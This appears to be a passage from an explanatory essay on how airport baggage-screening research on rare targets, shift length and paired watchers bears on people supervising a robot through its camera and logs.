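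The wording of the question may matter too. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared, but it returned in a later study that added a yes-or-no question after the choice.

Becker and colleagues consider the method impractical for airports, because every harmless bag would produce a suspect item. It could be easier to use with a robot's log. A reviewer could show the supervisor ten recent manoeuvres and ask which was the worst, and nobody would have to stop the robot because of the answer. Someone would still have to decide whether the worst one was a problem.

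### Shorter shifts and a second watcher

The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes during such a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' hit rate under a high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast.

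Suppose the robot supervisor's catch rate starts at 60%, falls steadily to 42% over 40 minutes and then levels off. Over five hours she would average about 43% and stop roughly nine of 20 problems. If a fresh person took over every 20 minutes, the average would rise to about 55%, or 11 of the 20, but nine problems would still get through.

Shorter stints leave supervisors idle between turns unless they have other work to do. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied had such work, because they rotated between four jobs at the checkpoint. Shorter stints also mean more handovers, and each one leaves the robot with a supervisor who doesn't yet understand the scene.

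A second watcher doubles the hours of supervision. If each watcher independently caught 60% of 20 problems, together they would catch 84% on average, but only 75% if four of the problems were outside the camera's view. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and another in which it didn't. They warn that the cost may be prohibitive. They also cite a cheaper measure, filming people while they search, which improved detection overall, although rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.
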